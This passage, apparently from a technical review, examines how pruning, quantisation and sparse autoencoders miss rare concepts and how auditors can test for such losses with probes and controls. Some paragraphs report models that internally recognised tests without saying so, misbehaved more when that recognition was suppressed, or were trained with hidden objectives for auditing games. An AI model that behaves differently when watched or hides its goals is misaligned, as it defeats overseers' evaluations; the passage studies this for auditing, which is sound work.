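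The consistency across methods makes this the best evidence here that pruning harms rare classes first, but the measure may exaggerate the pattern. A network that ranks images at random has an average precision roughly equal to the class's share of the images. That is about 0.38 for "no finding", which applies to 38% of the test X-rays, and about 0.003 for the rarest condition in the test set, which appears in 55 of the 21,081 images. Pruning can therefore remove nearly all of a rare class's original score but not a common one's.

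Khalid and colleagues suggest that a network learns several redundant ways to recognise common diseases, because it sees them often, and fewer ways to recognise rare ones. Deleting a given number of weights would then be more likely to remove every way of recognising a rare disease. They did not test this explanation. It fits Liao and colleagues' theory, described earlier, that the units with the smallest weights tend to encode rare features, but that theory alone would not explain why random pruning also harmed rare classes more.

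Khalid and colleagues found that SNIP preserved rare classes best in networks trained on medical images, but this may be partly because of when they pruned. They applied SNIP and GraSP before training, so the remaining weights could adapt, whereas they applied magnitude and random pruning after training and did not train the networks further.

Counting inactive units would have been very misleading about the effects of magnitude pruning. In one network trained on X-rays, 58% of the outputs at a late layer were close to zero before pruning. After magnitude pruning removed 95% of the weights, only 3% of the outputs were close to zero, although the network's performance had collapsed. Nearly all the gradients from the class score to that layer had vanished, so small changes in the active outputs no longer noticeably affected the answer.

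### A result that does not follow frequency

Pruning experiments on text have not shown the same link with class size. Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, applied Hooker and colleagues' method to BERT, an early transformer, and to an older kind of text network. They compared eight pruning methods on four datasets, with 30 training runs for each setting. Two of the datasets, one of news stories and one of scientific abstracts, had many classes of very unequal size.

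Apart from the most common classes, the affected texts were spread across the classes in roughly the same proportions as the full set of texts. They tended to be longer and to contain more difficult words. They also included many of the examples that cause the largest weight updates when used early in training.

This suggests that difficulty can matter more than class size. The method behind the published comparison of classes also retrained the network between rounds of pruning, which may matter because it gives the network a chance to relearn what it has lost. But a count of changed predictions doesn't measure harm. If a network already misclassified most texts from a rare class, changing those predictions may do no harm, and a class with only a few test texts can lose most of its accuracy while adding little to the count.

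### Rare words and facts in language models

In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) found a clearer effect of frequency in language models. They tested 27 models of 0.35 to 14 billion parameters at several levels of quantisation, down to about 2.6 bits per weight. Each model had to define 429 rare English words and, in a separate test, write sentences containing them.

At the strongest compression, models with fewer than two billion parameters gave 20% to 67% fewer correct definitions than before. Most models with more than about three billion lost little. The small models usually remained much better at using the words than at defining them. Before compression, Granite, a one-billion-parameter model, correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. The compressed version did not recognise the word, but still wrote a fluent sentence about taking "a dirge through Europe".

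To check whether rarity was responsible, Singh and colleagues also tested 100 common words. In all eight of the small models they compared, compression harmed definitions of rare words more than definitions of common ones, and the difference was significant in six. Even among the rare words, compression did more harm to the rarer ones in six of seven small models. This is good evidence that rarity matters when a small model loses much of its precision. The test measured only the models' answers, however, so a probe might still find traces of the lost meanings in their representations.

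Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text on average, was a poor guide to how many correct definitions a compressed model lost. It rose by similar amounts in two of the models, 44.7% and 47.6%, but the first lost 3.6% of its correct definitions and the second lost 43.6%. Model size was a better guide. Among Qwen2.5 models with the same token vocabulary, the 1.5-billion-parameter version lost 66.6% and the 7-billion-parameter version lost 3.6%.

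Rare facts are not always lost first, either. Singh and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Wu and colleagues tested eleven compression methods on three models with eight or nine billion parameters. The models lost a larger share of their original accuracy on questions about popular people and things than on questions about obscure ones. Singh and colleagues argue that this does not contradict their finding, because Wu and colleagues measured popularity by Wikipedia page views instead of word frequency, and tested models large enough to keep rare words as well as common ones.

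Pruning can also damage factual knowledge before fluency. According to *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025), question answering collapsed in almost every model tested once pruning exceeded 40% to 50%, while text prediction declined more gradually. This compares types of task, so it does not show whether the models lost rare facts before common ones.

Sometimes people want a model to lose specific content. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed attention heads (parallel parts of the attention step) that contributed little to a chosen benchmark. GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models then reproduced far fewer memorised passages from their training data, but did about as well on that benchmark as before, and sometimes better. This loss protects people whose private text is in the training data, but makes it harder for an investigator to find out what the model was trained on. The memorised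 passages need not be rare, since repetition makes text easier to memorise.

### When rarity predicts loss

Extra examples can sometimes help networks learn rare inputs, provided that those inputs have a consistent pattern. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) trained image networks on a mixture of 60% typical images, 20% unusual ones and 20% with random labels. In ordinary training, the networks gave the unusual and the mislabelled images similarly low probabilities of belonging to their labelled class. When the researchers added flipped and cropped versions of the images, the probabilities rose much more for the unusual images than for the mislabelled ones. The networks could learn the unusual images because they shared features with other members of their class. However, the test did not cover extreme rarity, since the unusual images were half as frequent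 as the typical ones in one version and merely atypical of their class in the other.

Rarity best predicts which concepts are lost when a method minimises average error and cannot keep everything. This is true of a linear variational autoencoder with a high noise threshold, a classifier with strong penalties, and a small language model with very few bits per weight. Rarity is a much weaker predictor when penalties are weak, the network has spare capacity, or it can retrain after compression. Difficulty also matters, since networks given 50 examples of each small class learned to recognise digits but not photographs.

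A concept that makes up a small share of the data can still have many examples. Its share determines how much variance it adds, while the number of examples limits how well a network can learn it. A phrase that occurs once in every ten million tokens still occurs a million times in a training set of ten trillion. A large language model may therefore have learned the phrase thoroughly even though it changes the effective rank too little to detect. An auditor has more reason to expect losses in a small, heavily compressed copy of a model than in the full-size original, so failing to find a concept in the copy is weak evidence that the original lacks it.

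## Whether a concept missing from a sparse autoencoder is missing from the model

A concept can also be missing from a sparse autoencoder when the model still represents it. Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024, could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the model's middle layer. Even in the largest autoencoder, with about 34 million latents, they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

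The search may have missed latents for a few boroughs, because it checked only the five most active latents on the last token of each prompt. But the model plainly had information about the other boroughs, so the dictionary probably lacked latents for most of them.

### Which concepts get a latent

Training a sparse autoencoder usually minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty λ on the total activation of the latents. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length a, in a direction of its own, to a share p of the inputs. Without a latent for the concept, the autoencoder loses a² on each of those inputs. With a latent of activation f, it loses

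(a − f)² + λf

This is lowest at f = a − λ/2, where it equals λa − λ²/4. The latent therefore saves (a − λ/2)² each time the concept occurs, and its average saving over all inputs is

p(a − λ/2)²

If there are fewer latents than concepts, the loss is lowest when the latents represent the concepts that reduce it most. As in the earlier variance arithmetic, a weak but common concept can therefore get a latent when a strong but rare one does not.

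This calculation treats each concept separately. In practice, a latent can also represent a mixture of several concepts, which lets a small dictionary partly capture each one.

Templeton and colleagues measured the effect of frequency with 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Elements that the training text mentions often almost always had a latent, while those it rarely mentions did not. In all three of their dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents:

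| Latents | Share dead | Live latents | One divided by live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million | 1 in 1.03 million tokens |
| 4.19 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | 1 in 11.7 million tokens |

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but represented concepts only about 11 times as rare, because most of the additional latents were dead. By the same rule, representing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents.

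Some of the additional live latents also represented concepts that the smaller dictionaries already covered. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the next and eleven in the largest, each for a narrower topic. Others were new, such as a group of earthquake latents with no nearby counterpart in the smallest dictionary.

The frequency rule does not prove that the model represents every missing concept well. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on text very similar to the model's training data, so a chemical element rarely mentioned in one was rarely mentioned in the other, and either the autoencoders or the model could have failed to learn it. The London boroughs are better evidence of a gap in the dictionary, because the model was shown to know them.

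A concept without its own latent may still be present in the autoencoder's output. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could specify by combining one latent for large cities that are not capitals with another for places in New York State. An auditor who looked for a single "New York City" latent would not find one.

### Reviving dead latents

If a sparse autoencoder misses rare concepts because some of its latents are dead, reviving those latents should help. One reason latents die is a large offset in the activations, which can be removed by subtracting the average activation. Two other remedies work during training, regardless of why the latents die.

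Anthropic's researchers used resampling in their 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity*. They periodically found latents that had stopped firing and pointed each one at an input chosen at random, with probability proportional to the square of the autoencoder's loss on that input. If one input in ten thousand has ten times the usual loss, each resampled latent has about a 1% chance of being pointed at such an input, which is a hundred times the share of such inputs in the data. Resampling therefore favours badly reconstructed inputs, which may include rare concepts. But training then resumes with the ordinary objective, which may shift the latent towards something more common.

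The other remedy is the auxiliary loss from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao and colleagues, 2024). It gives dead latents a separate job, which is to reconstruct what the live latents missed. If x is the activation vector and x̂ the autoencoder's reconstruction, the error is e = x − x̂. The dead latents with the largest inputs produce their own estimate ê of this error, and training adds a small multiple of

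‖e − ê‖²

to the loss. These latents receive a gradient again even though they contribute nothing to the main reconstruction. Gao and colleagues also started each latent's input weights in the same direction as its output weights. With both measures, only 7% of the latents were dead in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents and read activations from GPT-4.

A latent revived in this way learns whatever most reduces the remaining error on average. This could be a missing concept or a common component that several live latents each reproduce slightly inaccurately. Rare concepts are again at a disadvantage, but they face less competition because the live latents already account for most of the common ones.

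The auxiliary loss could even damage a working latent. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, treated a latent as dead once it had not fired for 100,000 tokens. A latent that perfectly detected a concept occurring once in 300,000 tokens would not fire in about 72% of 100,000-token stretches. The auxiliary loss would then train it to correct unrelated errors, which could pull it away from the concept it had learned.

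A low count of dead latents is therefore a poor measure of success. In Simon and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, one treatment revived most of the dead latents in a protein autoencoder but left it with fewer recognisable concepts.

### Live latents with gaps

A latent can fire often, have a sensible label and still miss some of the cases it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this failure feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They studied latents that seemed to detect a word's first letter. One fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", for which the dictionary had a separate latent. The "short" latent had absorbed the first-letter information, which made the general latent redundant for that word.

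The sparsity penalty favors having the latent for a specific concept also represent a more general one. Suppose "begins with S" and "is the word short" correspond to perpendicular directions, and the word "short" activates both with strength 1. If each direction has its own latent, both fire, and the penalty is 2λ, where λ is the penalty's weight. If the specific latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reproduce both by itself with an activation of √2, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. Limiting the number of active latents directly, as many newer designs do, favors the same arrangement, because one active latent gives as good a reconstruction as two.

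An auditor could easily overlook such a gap. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for toxic chemicals in general and another for a particular nerve agent. The general latent may fire on every toxic chemical except that nerve agent. If the auditor checks the general latent by reading the texts on which it fires, every text will fit the label. The auditor would find the gap only by testing the latent on texts already known to mention the nerve agent.

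Absorption requires a specific latent, so it should mostly affect cases common or strong enough to have one. The general latent would still fire on the rarest cases, so it could be more reliable for an obscure poison than for a famous one.

The Matryoshka sparse autoencoder aims to reduce absorption. Training requires the first few latents to reconstruct the input without the others, then a larger group that includes them to do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. The smallest group has no room for a "short" latent, so its general latents have to cover "short" themselves.

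### Autoencoders for one subject

Someone interested in a single subject can train a dictionary on text about it, where its concepts are no longer rare. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) call such a dictionary a specialised sparse autoencoder in *Decoding Dark Matter*. They start with an existing general autoencoder and a small sample of text on the subject, retrieve similar text from a large general collection, and continue training the autoencoder on the retrieved text.

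For physics, they expanded 9,200 tokens of sample text to 13.9 million tokens and compared several ways of choosing them:

- BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the sample.
- Dense retrieval compares vectors that represent the meaning of each text.
- TracIn reranks documents already found by one of these methods, favouring those whose effect on the autoencoder's weights is most like that of the sample.

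To test each autoencoder, Muhamed and colleagues replaced the language model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted physics text. At the same number of active latents, all the specialised autoencoders did better than one trained further on general text. Dense retrieval worked better than BM25, especially on physics text in a different format, and reranking improved the results slightly more. Training repeatedly on the small sample improved results on similar text but worsened them on the other format, probably because the autoencoder learned the sample's layout as well as its concepts.

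The specialised autoencoder also covered more of the rare words in physics papers. Muhamed and colleagues counted a word as covered if it was among the ten words that at least one latent most strongly promoted as the model's next token. This measure is indirect because a latent can promote a word without representing the concept behind it.

They also changed the training objective to give more weight to inputs with a high loss. The tilted loss over N inputs is

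(1/t) ln[(1/N) Σ exp(tLᵢ)]

where Lᵢ is the loss on input i and t sets the strength of the tilt. As t approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average, and as t grows, it approaches the largest single loss. Suppose 99 inputs have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 10. The average is 1.09, but with t = 1 the tilted loss is 5.41, and the hard input has about 99% of the weight in the gradient.

In a small autoencoder with 64 latents, a strong tilt lowered the error on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error. In the specialised physics autoencoder, the tilt further increased the coverage of rare words relative to common ones and produced broader latents, whose written descriptions better predicted when they would fire. Muhamed and colleagues recommend the tilt for detecting rare concepts and the ordinary loss for precise control over a model's behaviour. But the tilt gives more weight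 to any input that is hard to reconstruct, whatever the reason, so garbled text could receive as much weight as text about a rare hazard.

The most prominent result in the paper is a gain of 12.5%, which comes from a test of removing gender bias. A classifier had learned to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. Muhamed and colleagues deleted latents that encoded gender and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The 12.5 is the rise, in percentage points, in accuracy on the group that the classifier handled worst:

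| Latents deleted from | Accuracy on the worst group | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General autoencoder | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised autoencoder | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General autoencoder, cut to an eighth of its size | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised autoencoder of that smaller size | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Retraining the classifier removed most of the gain. The test did not use the tilted loss, and gender is not a rare concept in biographies, so the 12.5 points do not measure how many rare concepts specialisation recovers. The results from smaller dictionaries are more informative. Cutting the general autoencoder to an eighth of its size removed latents that the task needed. Training on relevant text recovered almost all of the lost accuracy, so the activations had contained the information throughout.

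An auditor can use this method to search for knowledge of nerve agents, because sample text about chemical weapons is easy to find. It is much less useful for finding a hidden trigger phrase on an unknown subject, because the auditor doesn't know what sample text to look for.

### A test with known concepts

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real language model's activations, so nobody can count how many a dictionary missed. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activations. Its standard benchmark has 16,384 concepts, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space. Some concepts can occur only when a more general one does, as "golden retriever" can occur only with "dog". About 34 of the 16,384 concepts are active in a typical input.

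The recommended autoencoder size for the benchmark is 4,096 latents, because real dictionaries also have fewer latents than the model has concepts. If each latent matches one concept, at least 12,288 concepts, three quarters of the total, have no latent of their own, although all of them are present in the model's activations by construction.

The latents were also imperfect detectors of the concepts they did match. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of the concept's occurrences that it detects) and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best design, a Matryoshka autoencoder, averaged about 0.88. Linear probes, trained with labels on the 4,096 most frequent concepts, averaged 0.974. The two averages may cover somewhat different concepts, but linear probes can recover at least the frequent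 concepts almost perfectly from the same activations.

An autoencoder could have low reconstruction error and no dead latents without finding the right concepts. The matching pursuit design picks latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best explains what remains of the input. It had the best reconstructions in the main comparison and no dead latents in any setting, but it matched the true concepts poorly, which made it one of the worst designs for an audit. Its reconstructions seem to have relied on the overlap between directions, which is unavoidable when 16,384 of them lie in a 768-dimensional space.

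These scores are averages over latents, so they do not show how recovery varies with frequency. The benchmark also contains no very rare concepts. Its least frequent ones have a base rate of about one in 2,000 inputs, which gives around 100,000 examples in a standard training run of 200 million. Mentions of a particular nerve agent or trigger phrase could be thousands of times rarer.

Some autoencoders in the benchmark had many apparently dead latents when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso allowed only about 15 latents to fire per input. These latents still fired occasionally, but far too rarely for the test to count them as alive. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think these autoencoders had settled into poor solutions, which would make the latents close to useless. But in a real model, a latent that fires this rarely could be a good detector of a rare concept.

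### What a rarely firing latent may be

Bouzid and colleagues found a useful latent in MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. It was active on 159 of 500,000 sampled token positions, or 0.03%. They used GPT-4o, a general language model, to describe the latent, and the result was "Elevation of the hemidiaphragm", which means that one half of the muscle below the lungs is raised. The description had an F1 score of 0.97, among the highest of all 16,384 latents.

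Unlike the F1 in SynthSAEBench, this one measures how well a description fits the latent's strong activations. Bouzid and colleagues gave GPT-4o the description and new text samples, and asked it to predict which samples would activate the latent, so the score does not measure how accurately MAIRA-2 diagnoses a raised hemidiaphragm. The samples without activation were chosen at random, so few would have involved similar findings. A harder test would use reports that mention the diaphragm in other ways. A second latent had the same description, so perhaps neither covers every case.

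Across the whole dictionary, Bouzid and colleagues found no correlation between how often a latent fired and how well its description predicted its activity. Only 288 latents scored above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5, the score expected from guessing. One latent fired on 99.3% of the samples but scored 0.40. Deleting the rarest latents would therefore have removed some of the highest-scoring ones.

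The opposite mistake is to count every rarely firing latent as a separate rare concept, which can greatly overestimate what the dictionary contains. In Neel Nanda's 2023 replication of Anthropic's early work, more than half of the autoencoder's latents fired very rarely, and nearly all of these had almost the same input direction. Latents that respond to the same direction tend to fire on the same inputs, so these could hardly have been thousands of separate detectors for rare concepts.

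Firing rates alone could not have distinguished these two cases. Comparing the latents' directions reveals duplicates, and reading the inputs on which a latent fires shows whether those inputs have anything in common. Even a latent that never fires in a test may be working, like network B's hazard marker. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was inactive on a sample of ten million tokens, but concepts near the limit of what their largest dictionary can capture occur only about once in 12 million tokens.

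### The dispute over auditing

Researchers disagree about whether tools with these gaps are worth using in audits. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that it had compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes at detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. A probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompt it had not been trained on. No single latent was enough, and probes on a small set of latents generalised less well. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

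In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues described a broader change at Google DeepMind. The team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them.

The comparison with probes is convincing for properties that auditors can name and give examples of. SynthSAEBench supports the same conclusion, and the weakness of sparse autoencoders on that benchmark cannot come from concepts that don't correspond to directions, because every concept in it does by design. But a sparse autoencoder's dictionary may reveal problems that auditors have not yet identified and so cannot train a probe for.

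Sam Marks and colleagues developed SHIFT, the method behind Muhamed and colleagues' test of gender bias, for cases where no labelled data separate the intended signal from an unwanted one. A person reads descriptions of the latents that a classifier relies on and deletes those that should be irrelevant. In Muhamed and colleagues' version, deleting latents from a general autoencoder raised accuracy on the worst group from 24.4% to 76.0%, compared with 41.5% when deleting individual units of the network. However, this version used labels to choose what to delete, so it shows how well the latents separate gender from profession but doesn't test whether a person would choose the right ones.

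In a 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders along with behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only prompt the model, failed. Because the successful teams had both the training data and the model's internals, their success is decent evidence that more access helps auditors, but weaker evidence that sparse autoencoders do.

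Anthropic has also used latents in audits before releasing models. In 2025 its researchers examined whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested. Using sparse autoencoders among other tools, they found internal representations of artificial or suspicious situations. Suppressing such representations made the model misbehave more often in some tests, which supports using latents in audits. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named this work as an influence on the Google DeepMind team's turn towards practical problems.

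These audits relied on latents the dictionary contained and did not need it to be complete. A latent for "this looks like a test" was useful even if many other concepts were missing. Showing that a model lacks a hazard is different, because an auditor who finds no latent for the hazard has to rule out that the dictionary missed it. Someone could accept every gap described above and still recommend sparse autoencoders for finding problems.

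Some researchers think the separate dictionary is unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most single units in modern networks are understandable on their own, and that much of the apparent confusion in an older image network came from flaws in its design. With ordinary improvements to that design, 99% to 100% of the units in its last layer became easy to interpret. If this holds for large language models, auditors could avoid the losses that a dictionary introduces. Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis. Muhamed and colleagues found evidence against it in at least one small language model, where latents separated gender from profession much better than single units did.

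Newer tools do not use a fixed list of directions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another copy to rebuild the vector from the description. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. AI agents with this tool also did better than the baselines on a benchmark that required them to investigate a deliberately misaligned model.

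A verbal description has no fixed number of slots for concepts, so a rare concept need not be left out to make room for a common one. But training still rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description could easily omit a concept that changes the activation only slightly, even if that concept is common.

Sparse autoencoders remain in use. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them "a valuable tool" and introduced a version that works with averages over a whole conversation turn. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has for now moved away from its long-term programme of fully explaining models by breaking them down into understandable parts. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

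Lindsey considers tools that read activations more urgent partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Tools that translate activations into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs on its models, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

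## How to test whether a loss is harmful

An auditor can use dead units, a low rank or a missing latent to decide where to look, but not to tell whether anything important is gone. To find out, the auditor can locate the loss and look for causes unrelated to content. They can then collect examples of the concepts that matter, probe for them before and after the loss, and change the activations to see whether behaviour changes. They can also plant known concepts to measure how many the search misses.

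This example and its figures are invented. A chemical company screens incident reports with a language model. To save money, it prunes the model, and the pruned copy works almost as well as the original on average. But 300 of the 1,000 dimensions in one of the copy's middle layers now hardly vary. A sparse autoencoder trained on that layer has no latent for disabled gas alarms or for network B's hazard (two particular chemicals stored side by side). The company asks an auditor whether the copy has lost these concepts.

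### Locate the loss

To test for a concept, the auditor trains one probe on the model's activations and another on the autoencoder's reconstructions of them. If only the second probe fails, the autoencoder has lost the concept but the model still has it. If both fail, either the layer has lost the concept or the probe can't detect it, and this comparison doesn't show which.

Google DeepMind's comparison of probes and sparse autoencoders, described earlier, included this test. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions were significantly worse than probes on the original activations at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. Latents also seem to add little to what ordinary probes detect. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and Rajamanoharan found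 no way of combining latents with ordinary probes that consistently beat combinations of ordinary methods alone.

A low reconstruction error cannot replace this comparison. Suppose two concepts are equally strong and equally common. If one autoencoder halves the strength of the first and another halves the strength of the second, their average errors are the same, but they distort different concepts. Deshpande (2026) proves in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* that two reconstructions with equal error and equal sparsity can differ in which properties a linear probe reads accurately.

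In the invented example, the auditor starts with 100 reports of each kind. A probe detects 93 of the disabled alarms and 60 of the storage hazards from the pruned copy's activations, but only 35 and 12 from the autoencoder's reconstructions. The missing alarms are clearly due to the autoencoder. For the storage hazards, the layer itself may also have lost information.

### Look for a cause unrelated to content

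The layer's activations have an offset of 15, which can make most of an autoencoder's latents inactive before training starts. The auditor subtracts the average activation and trains the autoencoder again. It now has a latent for disabled alarms, and a probe on its reconstructions detects 91 of the 100 alarm reports, but it still has no latent for the storage hazard.

Knowing the cause of a loss helps with the repair, but it does not show whether the loss was harmful. The cause of the first autoencoder's loss had nothing to do with alarms, yet anyone who relied on that autoencoder would have missed most disabled alarms.

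### Collect enough examples

Random text contains too few examples of a rare concept. Suppose a latent fires on each input independently with probability p. The chance that it never fires on n inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. If the latent never fires on n inputs, the auditor can be 95% confident that p is below 3/n.

Silence over 10 million tokens therefore shows only that the rate is below 3 in 10 million. A latent for a much rarer concept could be working perfectly:

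| The concept occurs once in | Chance that 10 million tokens contain no example | Tokens needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 0.005% | 3 million |
| 10 million tokens | 37% | 30 million |
| 100 million tokens | 90% | 300 million |
| 1 billion tokens | 99% | 3 billion |

Even these figures are optimistic, because mentions of a subject cluster in a few documents. If ten million tokens come from 10,000 documents, for example, the sample is closer to 10,000 independent observations than to ten million. Finding no instances of the concept then shows only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 documents contain it.

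Test sets rich in the concept are far more informative. If a latent doesn't activate on any of 100 texts that contain the concept, then by the same calculation it detects fewer than about 3% of such texts. But to build the test set, the auditor first has to list the concepts, with help from people who know which questions the model will have to answer.

The texts without the concept need to be chosen as carefully as those with it. Smith and colleagues took harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another, and found that probes could tell them apart by formatting, such as whether a request ended in a bracket. They removed these differences and added harder cases, such as prompts that quoted a harmful request but asked only how many words it contained.

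A rich dataset also helps in building the tool. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Safety examples were scarce, so they trained their autoencoder on 100 million tokens of general text and then on a smaller safety dataset. They ranked the latents by how much each one's response differed between preferred and rejected answers. GPT-4o rated the top 100 as much more relevant to safety than 100 random latents.

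In the invented example, the storage hazard occurs in one report in 10,000, so the auditor would need about five million random reports to get 500 examples. Instead, the auditor collects 500 from archives and from safety engineers who write new ones. Another 500 reports mention the same two chemicals stored safely apart, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising the chemicals' names. The auditor trains the probes on 300 reports of each kind and keeps 200 of each for testing.

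### Probe before and after the loss

Before training the probes, the auditor rescales every dimension to the same variance, so that low-variance dimensions count as much as high-variance ones. The auditor also checks whether random dimensions would help the probes as much as the low-variance ones do. Clapham and colleagues used both controls to show that collapsed latents still held information.

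A probe can also succeed by memorising its training examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

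The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the network with 1,000 hidden units can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its success is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

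Controls can also change which of two representations looks better. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which would help a probe memorise. An auditor who compares a model before and after a loss faces the same problem if the loss makes it easier or harder for the probe to memorise.

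*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are trivial and unlike language because they give each word a fixed random tag. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but it has only one control tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe whose control-task accuracy of 74.48% would make it the least selective of those tested, although other evidence suggested otherwise. The paper's explanation is that a representation may itself make the random task easier, in which case the control score does not measure the probe alone.

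The best control therefore depends on which shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's chain of reasoning would succeed. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well from position alone. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, so they had learned more than position.

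The auditor must also decide which tokens in a long text to use. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) found that the most reliable evidence of a concept lies in a few tokens with very high activations. On three text datasets, detection from these tokens had F1 scores of 0.64, 0.70 and 0.45, compared with 0.51, 0.52 and 0.28 from averaging over all tokens. Averaging over a whole incident report could hide one sentence about storage.

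In the invented example, most of the storage hazards come from a few plants, so a probe might recognise the plant instead of the hazard. As a control, the auditor gives all reports from each plant the same random label. A probe predicts these labels for new reports with 54% accuracy, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The auditor then measures the probe's recall for each concept, with the threshold set so that 1% of reports without the concept raise a false alarm:

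| Concept | Reports per 100,000 | Recall in the original | Recall in the pruned copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas leak | 9,000 | 98% | 98% |
| Disabled gas alarm | 990 | 95% | 94% |
| Two chemicals stored side by side | 10 | 96% | 58% |

If the auditor averaged recall across the three concepts, weighted by their frequency, the average would fall only from 97.7% to 97.6%. The separate figures show that the pruned copy has lost much of the information about the storage hazard. With 200 test reports, the margin of error on the 58% is about 7 points, so chance can't explain the drop.

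Some of the remaining information is in the faint dimensions. A probe on the 700 stronger dimensions detects 41% of the hazards. Adding the 300 faint dimensions raises this to 58%, while adding 300 random ones lowers it to 40%. A small nonlinear probe reaches only 60%, so the missing information is probably not just in a form that linear probes can't detect.

Even with the original's 96% recall, the probe would not be a practical alarm. Among a million random reports, it would correctly flag 96 of the 100 storage hazards but also raise about 10,000 false alarms. A test set in which half the reports describe the hazard measures recall well, but it can make a monitor look far more useful than it is in practice.

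Real tools can also improve on average while getting worse for particular concepts. Deshpande trained autoencoders on GPT-2 activations to preserve both the activations and what linear probes can read from them. This reduced the average distortion of the probes' predictions by 10.6% to 11.4% without increasing reconstruction error. But across thousands of randomly chosen prediction targets, ordinary autoencoders were clearly better on 9% to 10%.

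### Change the activations

Probes cannot show whether the model uses what they detect. In a second test, Deshpande replaced GPT-2's activations with the reconstructions and left the rest of the model unchanged. On a task of identifying which of two named people a sentence refers to, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 points lower with the autoencoders designed to help probes than with ordinary ones. Researchers retrain probes to fit a changed representation, but the model's later layers were not retrained in this test.

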